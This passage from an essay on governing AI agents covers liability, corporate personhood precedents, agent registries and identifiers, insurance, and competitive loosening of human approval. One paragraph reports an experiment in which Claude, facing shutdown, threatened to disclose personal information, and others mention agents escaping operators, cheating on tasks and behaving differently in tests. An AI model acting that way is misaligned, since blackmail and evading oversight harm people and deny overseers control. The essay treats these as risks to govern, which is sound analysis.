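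- **Custom rules.** Users decide how the agent should act and when it must ask. The system has to detect malicious rules that would disable its safeguards.
- **Editable memory.** Users can inspect and correct what the agent has stored about them. Makers could hide this in a settings menu, so regulators might also have to specify how easy it is to reach.
- **Sandbox status.** The screen shows whether the agent's sandbox is still holding. A poor measure could make a broken one look sound.

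Some of these features make agents easier to use, so makers already have commercial reasons to offer them. Feng and colleagues would therefore start with those that makers have the least reason to add, such as sandbox status, and have independent evaluators check that the features work. Such rules could also help victims in court. If the law required a working stop button to prevent a certain kind of damage, courts would presume that an agent without one was defective.

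Interfaces mainly help people who are watching, though, and the evidence on approval requests suggests that users soon pay less attention. Interfaces do even less for someone outside the conversation, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

### When a harmful choice is not a defect

A heater can be faulty because it was built wrong, with a loose wire for example, or because its design makes it tip over too easily. An agent that makes a harmful choice may have neither kind of fault. Suppose an agent that tidies home computers wrongly deletes personal files once in 100,000 runs, which is about ten times a day if it runs a million times a day. The maker can show that the software ran as intended, that no available model does better, and that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. It may then argue that the public is not entitled to expect perfection and that the lost files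 are bad luck. If courts accepted this, the maker would have little legal reason to prevent the losses.

A claimant can point to the permissions the maker gave the agent. The maker knew, or could easily have found out, that the agent would sometimes pick the wrong files. It could have let the agent move files to a bin for 30 days and reserved permanent deletion for the user. A court can judge that design without explaining why the model chose a particular folder. The maker would also struggle to use the EU Directive's exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered. That exemption depends on the most advanced knowledge available, which includes what becomes discoverable after launch if the product is still under the maker's control.

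This reply works best when a narrower permission would have been almost as useful. It is weaker in an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Claude had access to emails in a simulated company and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Reading and sending email are ordinary permissions for an office assistant. A court could ask why nobody had to approve outgoing messages, but requiring approval for all of them would remove much of the assistant's value. The court would probably have to judge the agent's behaviour, by deciding whether a product that resorts to blackmail is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. That question seems easy when the behaviour is this extreme, but it would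 be much harder if the agent had merely put misleading pressure on a customer to settle a bill.

The deployer may also have chosen the permissions. An employer that gives a non-defective agent too much access does not become its manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the product, so it may not be liable under the Directive. The victim would then have to rely on national law and usually show that the employer was careless. Official guidance could help the victim show this, because an employer that let an agent delete critical records without human approval would have to explain why it had ignored advice published by security agencies in five countries.

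## Corporations and other legal persons as precedents

An employer that gives an agent too much access is usually a company, and a company is itself an artificial entity that pursues goals. It is a legal person, meaning it can legally own property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Defenders of ordinary governance can argue that societies have controlled such powerful non-human agents for centuries. The strength of that argument depends on how the controls on companies work and whether they could also work on software.

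### How a company can decide what none of its members wants

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes an agent as something that can act on its beliefs to pursue its goals. He thinks firms and states qualify because economists and political scientists cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. He excludes the pedestrians on a street and workers who merely go on strike together. List also suggests that a company is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics.

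*Group agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) defends the view that group agents exist over and above their members, without appealing to anything as mysterious as a collective consciousness. A sceptic might reply that "the company wants higher profits" is shorthand for what its managers want. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) shows why the shorthand can fail, using the example of three employees who own a company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss.

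| | Is the danger serious? | Would the protection work? | Can we bear the loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote directly on the pay rise, all three vote to keep it. But if the chair takes a vote on each of the three questions and derives the decision from the results, every question passes by two to one, and the company gives up a pay rise that every member wanted to keep. Voting directly avoids that result but leaves the company with contradictory views. Pettit argues that many groups with a purpose accept decisions their members oppose to avoid contradicting themselves, because they have to give consistent reasons for what they do. Earlier decisions can have the same effect. A board that has promised customers stable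 prices and staff higher wages may have committed itself to a dividend cut that most directors oppose.

Some philosophers object that this account ignores tactical voting. If employee A knows the chair's procedure, she can vote that the danger is not serious even though she believes it is. That question then fails by two to one, and she keeps her pay rise. Her tactics explain the outcome better than any belief held by the company. This is a fair objection to treating companies as minds, but the law does not need to settle it, because it requires only a decision that it can attribute to the company.

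Companies, like AI systems, can produce outcomes that nobody wanted. But an investigator can read a company's minutes, see how each person voted and ask them why. An AI model has no members to question, and its own account of its reasons may be wrong.

When the law looks only for guilty individuals, it can fail to assign enough responsibility for harm a company causes. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap and thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed it. He expects similar gaps when an AI system does harm even though its makers and operators were reasonably careful, but he doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses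 those makers and operators.

### The levers that control companies

Suppose a waste company saves 50,000 euros by tipping solvent into a river. The company's founders had to register it, so the authorities and the people downstream know whom to pursue. They also had to name directors, whom a court can fine, ban from running companies or, for some crimes, send to prison. The company files accounts, and an auditor may notice that it never paid for proper disposal. If the people downstream win a lawsuit, officials can seize the company's lorries and bank balance. Prosecutors can charge the company as well as the driver. If the owners emptied its bank accounts to cheat the victims, a judge may occasionally make the owners themselves pay. As a last resort, a court can dissolve the company, which means selling what it owns, paying its creditors and ending its legal existence.

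| Lever | What it acts on | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company's identity | A register of agents, still mostly a proposal |
| Named directors | People who fear fines, bans and prison | A named person at the deployer |
| Accounts and audit | Knowledge of what the company did | Logs that the agent cannot alter |
| Seizable assets | The company's property | A deposit, insurance or the deployer's own money |
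| Criminal liability | The company's money, reputation and permission to trade | None for the agent, though its deployer may be liable |
| Looking through to the owners | The owners' personal wealth | Tracing the agent to its deployer or developer |
| Dissolution | The company's existence | Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials, which leaves copies on other machines |

Most of the counterparts act on a person or company behind the agent. The levers work on companies in the same way, since a fine matters to a company only because its owners and managers care about money.

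In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the U.S. Supreme Court settled that a company can commit a crime under American law. In 1904, the railway's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was mostly 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to refund five cents to keep a Detroit sugar dealer from shipping by water. Under the Elkins Act of 1903, anything an employee did within the scope of the job also counted as the railway's act. A jury convicted the railway and its assistant traffic manager on six counts. The manager's fines came to $6,000 and the railway's to $108,000.

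The railway's lawyers argued that fining a company takes property from every stockholder and so punishes the innocent for the guilty. The court upheld Congress's power to treat the managers' acts and knowledge as the railway's own. It observed that companies carried on most interstate commerce, and it refused to let an old doctrine that companies could not commit crimes exempt them. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the decision a serious mistake, because making one party a criminal for another's act contradicts the ethical basis of criminal law. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends criminal liability for companies that can make moral judgments and act on them. A company with an ethics committee and a compliance department might meet that condition, but it is far from clear that any current AI agent does.

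For AI agents, the more useful part of the U.S. Supreme Court decision may be the rule it restated for civil claims. A company must pay for harm its employee does within the scope of the job, even if the employee acted recklessly or against express orders. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a deployer could not escape liability by showing that it had told the agent not to delete the files. A reviewer of List's paper suggested a similar approach. The court would ask only whether the agent had acted unreasonably while advancing its deployer's purposes, without deciding whether software can be guilty.

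Fines also deter less when a company can't pay them. If the waste company has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 500,000 euros to make tipping the solvent unprofitable on average. If the company owns only 20,000 euros, the expected penalty is at most 2,000 euros, so no fine can deter it. The threat of prison or a ban can still deter its directors, however little the company owns. An agent that was a legal person with 20,000 euros in its account would be just as hard to deter with fines, and it might have no directors to threaten. Compulsory insurance could compensate its victims, but the incentive to prevent harm would then fall on the insurer and whoever paid the premiums.

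### The ship that answered for its captain

The law has sometimes acted against a thing without first finding fault with its owner. Under admiralty law, the law of the sea, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can order its sale. One example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844). The *Malek Adhel*, an armed merchant ship, left New York for California in June 1840. Over the next few weeks, its captain, Joseph Nunez, attacked or stopped several ships without provocation, including British and Portuguese vessels. The owners, a New York firm, had not authorised the attacks or known about them.

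The court held that the innocent owners could still lose the ship, because the law treated the vessel as the offender. Justice Joseph Story defended the rule as the only adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate the victims, without claiming that a ship could have a guilty mind. An owner who sends out a ship implicitly accepts the risk of losing it through the crew's conduct.

This is arguably a better model for agents than the company is, because it needs no theory of what the agent intended. A legislature could let victims collect from any account or deposit attached to an agent, regardless of who owned it or how careful the owner had been. Victims would not have to find the owner first, which would help when an agent crosses borders or its deployer hides. The owner would also have a reason to choose the agent carefully, as shipowners did with their captains.

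But a ship is valuable, hard to hide and must eventually enter a port. Seizing it also stops it from attacking anyone else. An agent's owner may lose almost nothing when one copy is seized, and another copy can continue the work on another machine. The rule would therefore have to attach to something scarce, such as money or computing hardware.

### Proposals to make agents legal persons

In 1992, the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property on someone else's behalf. One objection was that an AI could not pay for its mistakes, and he answered that insurance could cover them. As List notes, Solum also thought the case for giving AI systems a constitutional right to free speech would be easy if this had the best consequences for humans, for instance by producing useful information. The right would be justified by its benefit to people, just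 as a university can own buildings because this helps it to teach.

List builds on this distinction. He would give companies and AI systems only derivative rights, and only where those rights promote the interests of beings that matter in themselves. He suspects that AI systems with limited autonomy do not yet meet this condition, though more capable ones might.

In 2017, a European Parliament report asked the European Commission to explore a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for any damage they caused. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves of responsibility for their machines. List replies that legal personhood for companies doesn't absolve directors, and that electronic personhood need not absolve manufacturers. That is true in principle, but limited liability protects a company's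 owners unless a court makes an exception. A badly drafted law could protect manufacturers in the same way by letting them set up each agent as a separate legal person with almost no assets.

List would also allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can make moral judgments, know enough to make them and can control their choices, or if their legal representatives take on full responsibility. Money or insurance would back either arrangement. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulty and the other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also doubts that transferring liability closes the responsibility gap by itself, because there must be an independent reason to hold the group that accepts liability responsible. A company that agrees to pay for an agent's mistakes can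 compensate victims, but it does not always deserve blame for those mistakes. For ordinary governance, payment may be enough in most cases.

An agent might also gain some of a company's powers without any new law. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that existing American rules could allow this in four steps:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company as its only member.
2. The company adopts an operating agreement, the document that governs how it acts.
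3. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular software system decides.
4. The person leaves, and the company continues without any human members.

The software would control a legal person without becoming one, and could own property and sign contracts through it. One objection is that legislators never intended this. A model law that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, although Bayern thought the operating agreement could override that rule. A court might also refuse to honour the arrangement. Even so, a company with one inattentive human member would work almost as well and would need no clever legal argument. Requiring companies to register and name their directors is therefore useful only if somebody checks that those directors are really in charge.

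### Duties without rights

A more recent proposal, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), would give agents legal duties but not legal personhood. It starts from the fact that people use computers to commit crimes and other wrongs. As agents become able to do computer work as well as human experts, they will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design agents that obey the law, even when their users would prefer otherwise.

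*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains the central legal idea that an agent could be a legal actor, accountable for its duties, without the full rights of a legal person. The paper finds a partial precedent in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. The proposal differs from the electronic personhood that people worry about, because an agent would gain no property or limited liability to hide behind.

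The case is strongest where an agent replaces a government official. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before giving agents government power, governments should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. A police officer can refuse an illegal order to search a journalist's home, and a minister who wants the search may have to ask several officers. If agents did the work, the minister might need to give only one instruction.

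In comments on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post in which O'Keefe introduced the idea, a critic questioned whether many laws were worth building into AI. The critic argued that an AI that follows human preferences will already obey any law that is obviously good in every circumstance. O'Keefe answered that he meant a defined set of rules, not every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. Somebody would still have to choose the rules. An agent that obeys every local law could help a repressive government, but one that obeys only some laws puts its developer's judgment above the legislature's.

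Making agents obey reliably is a harder problem. Many laws depend on what is reasonable or what someone intended, so an agent would need to interpret them in situations its developer never tested. It might also comply in tests but not in use. Courts can use legal duties to judge what an agent should have done, but those duties don't make the agent comply. The proposal therefore depends much more on alignment than a bank's payment cap does, and it works best as a supplement to limits that hold even if the agent disobeys.

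### Rights as a safety measure

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further and would give rights to some future AI systems that have human-level abilities and make and carry out long-term plans. They expect such systems to be misaligned by default, which would put them in strategic competition with humans. An earlier summary of the paper describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

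Suppose, for example, that peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. A side that attacks alone gets 4, and its victim gets 0. By attacking, a side gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose to change these payoffs by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have under private law. Their argument concerns human safety rather than the welfare of AI. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection many animals have, would make little difference. Economic rights would let humans and AI systems trade repeatedly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein (2024) compares this to the way trade between countries promotes peace.

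If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner, because an attack would yield only 4. But if one side expected an attack, striking first would still yield 1 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible without guaranteeing it, and each side has to trust the other to keep it. An AI system would have to believe that courts would protect its property from the people who could switch it off. The gains from trade would also have to last, and they might not if AI systems came to need little from humans.

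The harm an agent could do is also harder to limit if it owns money, because it can then rent computing power, hire people and pay lawyers. The history of companies suggests that such rights can expand. Legislatures gave companies legal powers so that they could do business, and the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010 gave them broad freedom to spend money on political speech. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations can keep control through permissions have little reason to accept these risks for today's agents. The proposal makes more sense to people who expect those controls to fail.

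### Whether societies have really governed companies

The history of companies gives the optimistic view considerable support. Large companies have far more money, staff and expertise than any individual, yet most pay their debts and taxes, honour contracts and recall dangerous products when ordered to. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911, when it dominated the American oil business. Lawmakers assumed that companies would pursue profit and controlled them by changing which actions were profitable, without first making companies benevolent. This closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limiting agents from outside instead of relying on alignment.

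But companies often profit by passing harm to outsiders who have no say in their decisions, as the waste company did. List's examples include deforestation and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP, the company in charge of the well, later pleaded guilty to felonies over the deaths of 11 workers and agreed to pay $4 billion in that case, but this punishment came after the oil had reached the coast. Companies can also influence the bodies meant to restrain them, through lobbying, job offers or superior technical knowledge, as in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Societies have been able to live with this kind of control because they could usually survive a single company's failures.

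Even that partial success depended on features of companies that agents may lack. List points out that a company cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. Paying the sugar rebates required letters between managers, a cashier's draft and a signed receipt. Each step involved someone who could have refused, kept a copy or told the authorities, and the letters helped to prove the case.

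Companies also act slowly enough for courts to respond. The railway paid the first rebate in August 1904, and it still existed to pay the fine when the Supreme Court ruled in February 1909. In four and a half years, a developer could replace the model behind an agent many times, so a court might have to judge a system that no longer existed.

Copying distinguishes agents from corporations less clearly. Anyone with a little money can register a hundred companies, and criminals use such shells to hide assets. But shell companies need staff to do the work of real ones, which costs money and creates witnesses, while a hundred copies of an agent can do that work without staff. Combining shell companies with agents, as Bayern's scheme would, removes much of the practical limit on what the shells can do.

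The precedent therefore gives good support for governing agents that an identifiable company deploys, because legal controls can act on the company and the people who run it, but little support for treating the agent itself as the person to govern. Most of what made corporate control work would be preserved if agents stayed legally dependent on a deployer with assets and answerable directors, and lost if agents became companies of their own.

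Even an agent with no legal status can make the company that uses it harder to hold to the law. If a railway replaced its traffic managers, cashier and clerks with agents, it would still have a registered name and assets to seize, but far fewer employees who could refuse an illegal order or report it. Auditors and prosecutors would have to rely more on records the company keeps about its own software. Under the law-following proposal, agents would refuse some of the illegal orders that employees would have refused, provided the agents refused as reliably at work as in tests.

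## Registration, number plates and licences as models for tracing agents

A court can make a company pay for what its agent did only if someone can identify the company. Early motor vehicles posed a similar problem, because a driver could injure a stranger and drive away before anyone identified him. Governments responded with rules that make most vehicles traceable, and several proposals for AI agents borrow from those rules.

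### What each part of the vehicle regime does

Suppose a van knocks down a cyclist and drives off, but a witness remembers the number plate. The police look up the plate in a register and find the van's keeper, a plumbing firm. The register doesn't show who was driving, but in Britain the firm must give the police the driver's name, and refusing is an offence. The driver's licence links that name to a person who has proved his identity and passed a test, and a court can take the licence away.

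If the van had false plates, the police would need its vehicle identification number, which the maker stamps on the body and which stays the same when the van changes owner. Regular inspections help keep the register accurate, because an examiner sees the van and its number together. Compulsory insurance compensates the cyclist even if the firm is bankrupt. Many countries also have a fund that pays when nobody can trace the driver. Leaving the scene is itself a crime, because a driver who expected a large claim might otherwise gain by fleeing.

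### The counterparts for agents

An agent identifier is the counterpart of a number plate. It is a credential that shows others which agent is acting, on whose behalf and with what authority. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session. Instances of the same model need separate identifiers because they can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The identifier would have one part for the system and one for the instance, and would link to further information, such as past incidents and any other instances that the instance created.

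An attacker could alter an identifier on its way to a website, forge one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures protect against alteration and forgery, and cryptographically linking the identifier to each of the agent's outputs protects against its use with a different agent. A website could therefore check an agent's identifier more thoroughly than a witness can check a number plate.

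Finding an agent's keeper requires someone to verify the identity of a person or company and link it to the agent, much as a vehicle register links a number plate to a keeper. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The name need not be public. Several parties may share responsibility, including the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its work and their employer. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. A register could reduce it by making one party accept the keeper's role before anything goes wrong.

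A driver's licence shows both that someone has permission to drive and that an examiner found them competent. For agents, the two would probably be separate. The user would grant permission, and a certificate could describe the agent's abilities, tools and level of supervision. But certifiers can be careless. Chan and Wei's paper gives the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites it had not certified.

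To inspect AI models, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose "model deployment cards", regular reports in which AI companies would describe how their models behave in use, including any attempts to escape or cheat on tasks. Each report would cover a model as a whole, so it would resemble a manufacturer's accident statistics more than an inspection of one vehicle.

The crime of leaving the scene of an accident has no established counterpart for AI agents. A legislature could make it an offence to remove an agent's identifier or delete its logs after an accident. The offence would have to apply to the people running the agent, and it would work only if investigators could find them without the missing identifier or logs.

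### Why insuring agents is harder than insuring cars

A state could require deployers to buy insurance before they register an agent. Insurers would need to estimate how often agents cause losses. Chan and Wei's paper suggests that records of how often people reject an agent's proposed actions could help.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a loss of 10,000 euros. The insurer expects about 1,000 claims a year, at a total cost of 10 million euros. If the accidents are independent, as most car crashes nearly are, the number of claims will stay close to 1,000 each year and seldom exceed 1,100.

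Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model, and that about once a century a faulty update makes every one of them cause a loss. The average cost is still 10 million euros a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and a billion euros in the bad one. The insurer might refuse to cover such an event or limit how much it would pay, which would leave victims without compensation when most of them needed it. Compulsory insurance for agents might therefore need a government guarantee, or a limit on how many agents built on one model each insurer can cover.

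### One booking, from credential to claim

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent could prove its authority through a system built on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people sign in to one website with an account from another or let an app read their calendar. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would add an independent registry that hides the owner's name until somebody has a good reason to see it.

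Suppose a choir secretary asks an agent to book a hall for a concert, for up to 800 euros. If the two proposals worked together, the booking would go like this:

1. The secretary signs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token, a short digital record confirming who she is.
2. She registers the agent, perhaps automatically when she creates it. The agent gets its own token, and the registry records that it acts for the choir.
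3. She signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and allows the agent to book a hall for up to 800 euros until Friday.
4. The agent presents its credentials to a hall's booking site. The site checks who issued them, whether they are still valid and whether they allow this booking. It would refuse a booking for 900 euros.
5. The site accepts the booking and logs the time, the agent's identifier and the authority it presented.

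A choir's AI agent books three halls to secure a date, but the choir uses only one. The owner of an empty hall, who turned away a wedding party, takes the agent's logged identifier to the registry. After the proper legal steps, the registry discloses the choir's name, and the owner bills the choir.

The system finds the responsible party but doesn't prevent the harm. Each hall's owner saw an authorised agent asking for one room at an acceptable price. To protect privacy, the registry would also give each site a different identifier for the same agent, so the owners could not have spotted the triple booking by comparing records. The registry might have detected it by logging every check, but the log would also show where every agent went.

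Some limits are easier to put in a credential than others. South and colleagues propose that a credential mainly list the accounts, files and services an agent may use, because ordinary software can enforce such a list. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to rely on alone. A spending limit is easy to check, but a rule such as "book only one hall" is harder because no single site has a record of all the bookings.

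A thief could also steal the agent's digital key and make bookings in the choir's name. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) notes that ordinary keys prove neither who is operating an agent nor that its code is unaltered. It proposes combining a biometric check on the operator with a cryptographic proof of which program ran. Chan and Kolt warn that investigators should not treat an identifier as conclusive evidence, since innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show that somebody misused theirs.

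### Registering developers, models and agents

A state can keep a list of car makers, approve a model of car, or register each car on the road. It could similarly register AI developers, models or individual agents, but only a register of agents would let the hall owner find the choir.

New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to register with the state. Officials can then see which companies build the most powerful models and whom to contact about them, but not which agents are running or who deployed them. If an unknown agent broke into a hospital's computers, police with a complete list of developers would at most know which companies to ask.

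A register of models would give governments more technical information. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a proposal for countries to begin by collecting basic information about who is training the most sophisticated models. Hadfield, who helped develop the idea, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that developers should confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks to the government. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration could quickly stop its use.

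Her separate proposal for agents is meant to help people find someone to sue. An agent would need a public link to a person or business that can answer for it, much as a company has to register an address for legal papers. Anyone doing business with the agent would have to check its registration, which the state could revoke if the agent broke the rules.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a register with three tiers. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier records more about the agent and offers legal protection in return, which gives deployers a reason to join. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the details would include the agent's purpose, deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy. It also finds that the EU's register of high-risk AI systems probably misses most agents, because they fall outside the uses it covers.

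Hadfield rejects the view that AI is "normal technology" that ordinary legal methods can regulate effectively. Yet her remedy, registration, is an old one that she traces through land records, medieval guilds and vehicles. Her disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is partly about how much governments still have to build. Although registers are a familiar type of institution, one can't control agents until it exists, and her comparison with companies doesn't show that governments will create it in time.

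### What exists in late 2026

Work on technical standards is further along than work on public registers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In a concept paper, NIST (2026) asked how organisations identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do, and it received more than 600 responses.

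In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles based partly on those responses (summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Each agent should have its own identity, separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. Many agents today borrow a person's login instead, which can make it impossible to tell whether the person or the agent acted. The principles also include least privilege, temporary and revocable access, and logs that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

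Internet standards groups are mostly adapting existing tools. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that they usually treat agents as "workloads" (programs whose identity an organisation's own systems certify) rather than as users. One scheme adds a credential that ties the agent to a human or organisational owner. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, includes a sample credential for an email assistant. The credential names the model, its provider and the user who delegated the task, lists permissions such as reading and drafting emails, and expires after a day.

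Industry protocols also let agents connect to tools and to each other. In early 2025, South and colleagues found that one of the best known, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, handled communication and optional access controls but not full identity management. Developers have since combined it with a newer version of OAuth. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a conference that the law still relies on credit card rules to protect people when agents make fraudulent purchases online. She welcomed the new protocols but thought lasting trust would need regulation.

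### Copies, missing bodies and open models

Unlike a van, an agent can be in several places at once, because it can copy itself in seconds. The copies may then receive different instructions. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want identifiers to track agents that split, multiply or merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. In Chan and Kolt's paper, copies would get new identifiers linked to the original. If an agent created dozens of others to make scam calls, the police could follow the links from any copy back to the person who started the original agent.

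But the company running an agent can't always tell when a new one appears. A user might combine two rented agents into a third system on a private computer, or paste one agent's history into a new session, which breaks the link between the two. Registering the deployer once and letting it issue credentials to its agents would be more practical than asking a public office to register each copy. The deployer would then be responsible for any agent that carried its credentials, however briefly the agent ran.

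An agent also has no body to carry a plate. Any bystander can read a van's plate, whether or not the driver cooperates, but an agent's identifier is visible only to the services that receive it. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list never dealt with the agent responsible, so she would depend on the gym to ask for an identifier, log it and help her use it to trace the agent.

Openly released models are the hardest case because anyone can run one on a private machine without giving a name. Chan and Kolt's paper suggests a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to check websites. This would help honest users who run their own agents. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address. A similar service for agents could give each one a unique number without identifying anyone to sue, unless it also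 checked the owner's identity. An agent that had escaped its operators might have nobody to register it.

Drones are a closer comparison than vans because their operators are somewhere else. American rules require most registered drones to broadcast by radio an identification number, their position, and the position of their operator or take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the number to an owner. Enforcement started six months late, in March 2024, partly because some operators had trouble getting the add-on transmitters for older drones. Agents would need only software, so their operators could comply with a similar rule faster. But someone smuggling drugs into a prison can remove the transmitter or build a drone without one, and a criminal can just as easily run an agent without an identifier.

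### Refusing agents that won't identify themselves

An agent usually needs somebody else's service to do its work, unlike a drone, which can still fly without a transmitter. If a bank, telephone company or booking site refuses unidentified agents, they can't open accounts, make calls or reserve halls there. A register can therefore be useful even if many agents never join it. Similarly, most websites adopted encrypted connections after browsers began warning users about sites without them, although nobody forced every site to do so.

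This approach works best where harm requires cooperation from a business that already checks its customers. Chan and Kolt's paper gives the examples of large payments and services for contacting people. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu add renting AI chips and making biological materials. A thief with an unidentified agent might still break into a computer, but would find it harder to buy computing power or move stolen money. Some of these transactions could shift to less regulated services, and cryptocurrency would let agents bypass banks.

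Sites also have to recognise agents before they can refuse them. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu cite a report from the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans. Puzzles meant to distinguish people from software are unreliable, and an agent using its owner's login can look like the owner. Refusal does nothing against an attacker that exploits a flaw in a server, because it never asks for service. Registration can therefore help much more with ordinary commerce than with cyberattacks.

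People lose more privacy as more sites require identification. Records of an agent's activity could reveal its owner's health, politics or plans to expose an employer's wrongdoing, and people without agents might have to prove repeatedly that they are human. A registry that keeps owners' names hidden from sites reduces the privacy risk but becomes a target for hackers and governments. Chan and Kolt's paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly in settings where agents can have a large effect. Under its proposal, unidentified agents could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

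Identification could also concentrate market power. People who run their own agents may have to switch to a large provider if popular sites accept only that provider's credentials. A retailer with its own shopping agent could block a competitor's agent and cite safety as the reason. To prevent this, regulators could require large sites to accept credentials from any issuer that meets a public standard, and to give a reason when they refuse an agent with such credentials.

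## How competition loosens the limits on agents

A hotel site that refuses unidentified agents also turns away the paying guests who book through them, and a competitor may accept those bookings. Many other limits on agents also slow work or lose business, so the people who set them have a reason to relax them. Delegation creep is the gradual loosening that results. It is a serious threat to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because their controls work only while deployers leave them switched on.

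### From approving every booking to approving none

Suppose a travel company uses an agent to rebook customers after airlines cancel their flights. At first, a clerk has to approve every new booking. The agent prepares one in 20 seconds, and the clerk takes two minutes to check it. Nobody minds the delay on an ordinary day, but when a storm strands 600 customers, checking their bookings takes 20 hours of work, or four hours for a team of five.

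Almost all the agent's proposals are fine, so the clerks start approving them out of habit and catch fewer of the bad ones. Their manager can now argue, with some truth, that the approvals achieve little. Meanwhile, a rival lets its agent rebook without approval, and its customers get the last seats on the evening flights. The travel company responds by dropping approval for bookings under 300 euros and, after a quiet month, for all bookings. The supplier of the agent software sees that most of its customers have loosened the approval setting and makes the looser setting the default, so companies that never discussed approval now get it automatically.

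The company then reorganises around the faster service. It moves four of the five clerks to other jobs, promises customers a new seat within ten minutes and stops teaching new staff how fares work. If the agent later makes a serious mistake, bringing back the approvals would mean hiring people, training them and breaking the promise. The company has given up most of its control over bookings through a series of small decisions that each looked sensible at the time.

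### Why better agents make approval more expensive

The argument that competition favours autonomy is older than today's agents. In 2016, the independent writer Gwern considered the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave every action to a person. He argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such systems would lose out to agents because the person becomes the slowest part of the process.

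His reasoning uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a job takes 54 minutes of work and six minutes of human approval, dropping the approval saves a tenth of the time. If an agent can do the work in six minutes, the job takes 12 minutes, and dropping the approval saves half the time. The same six-minute approval is a much larger handicap when the work is faster.

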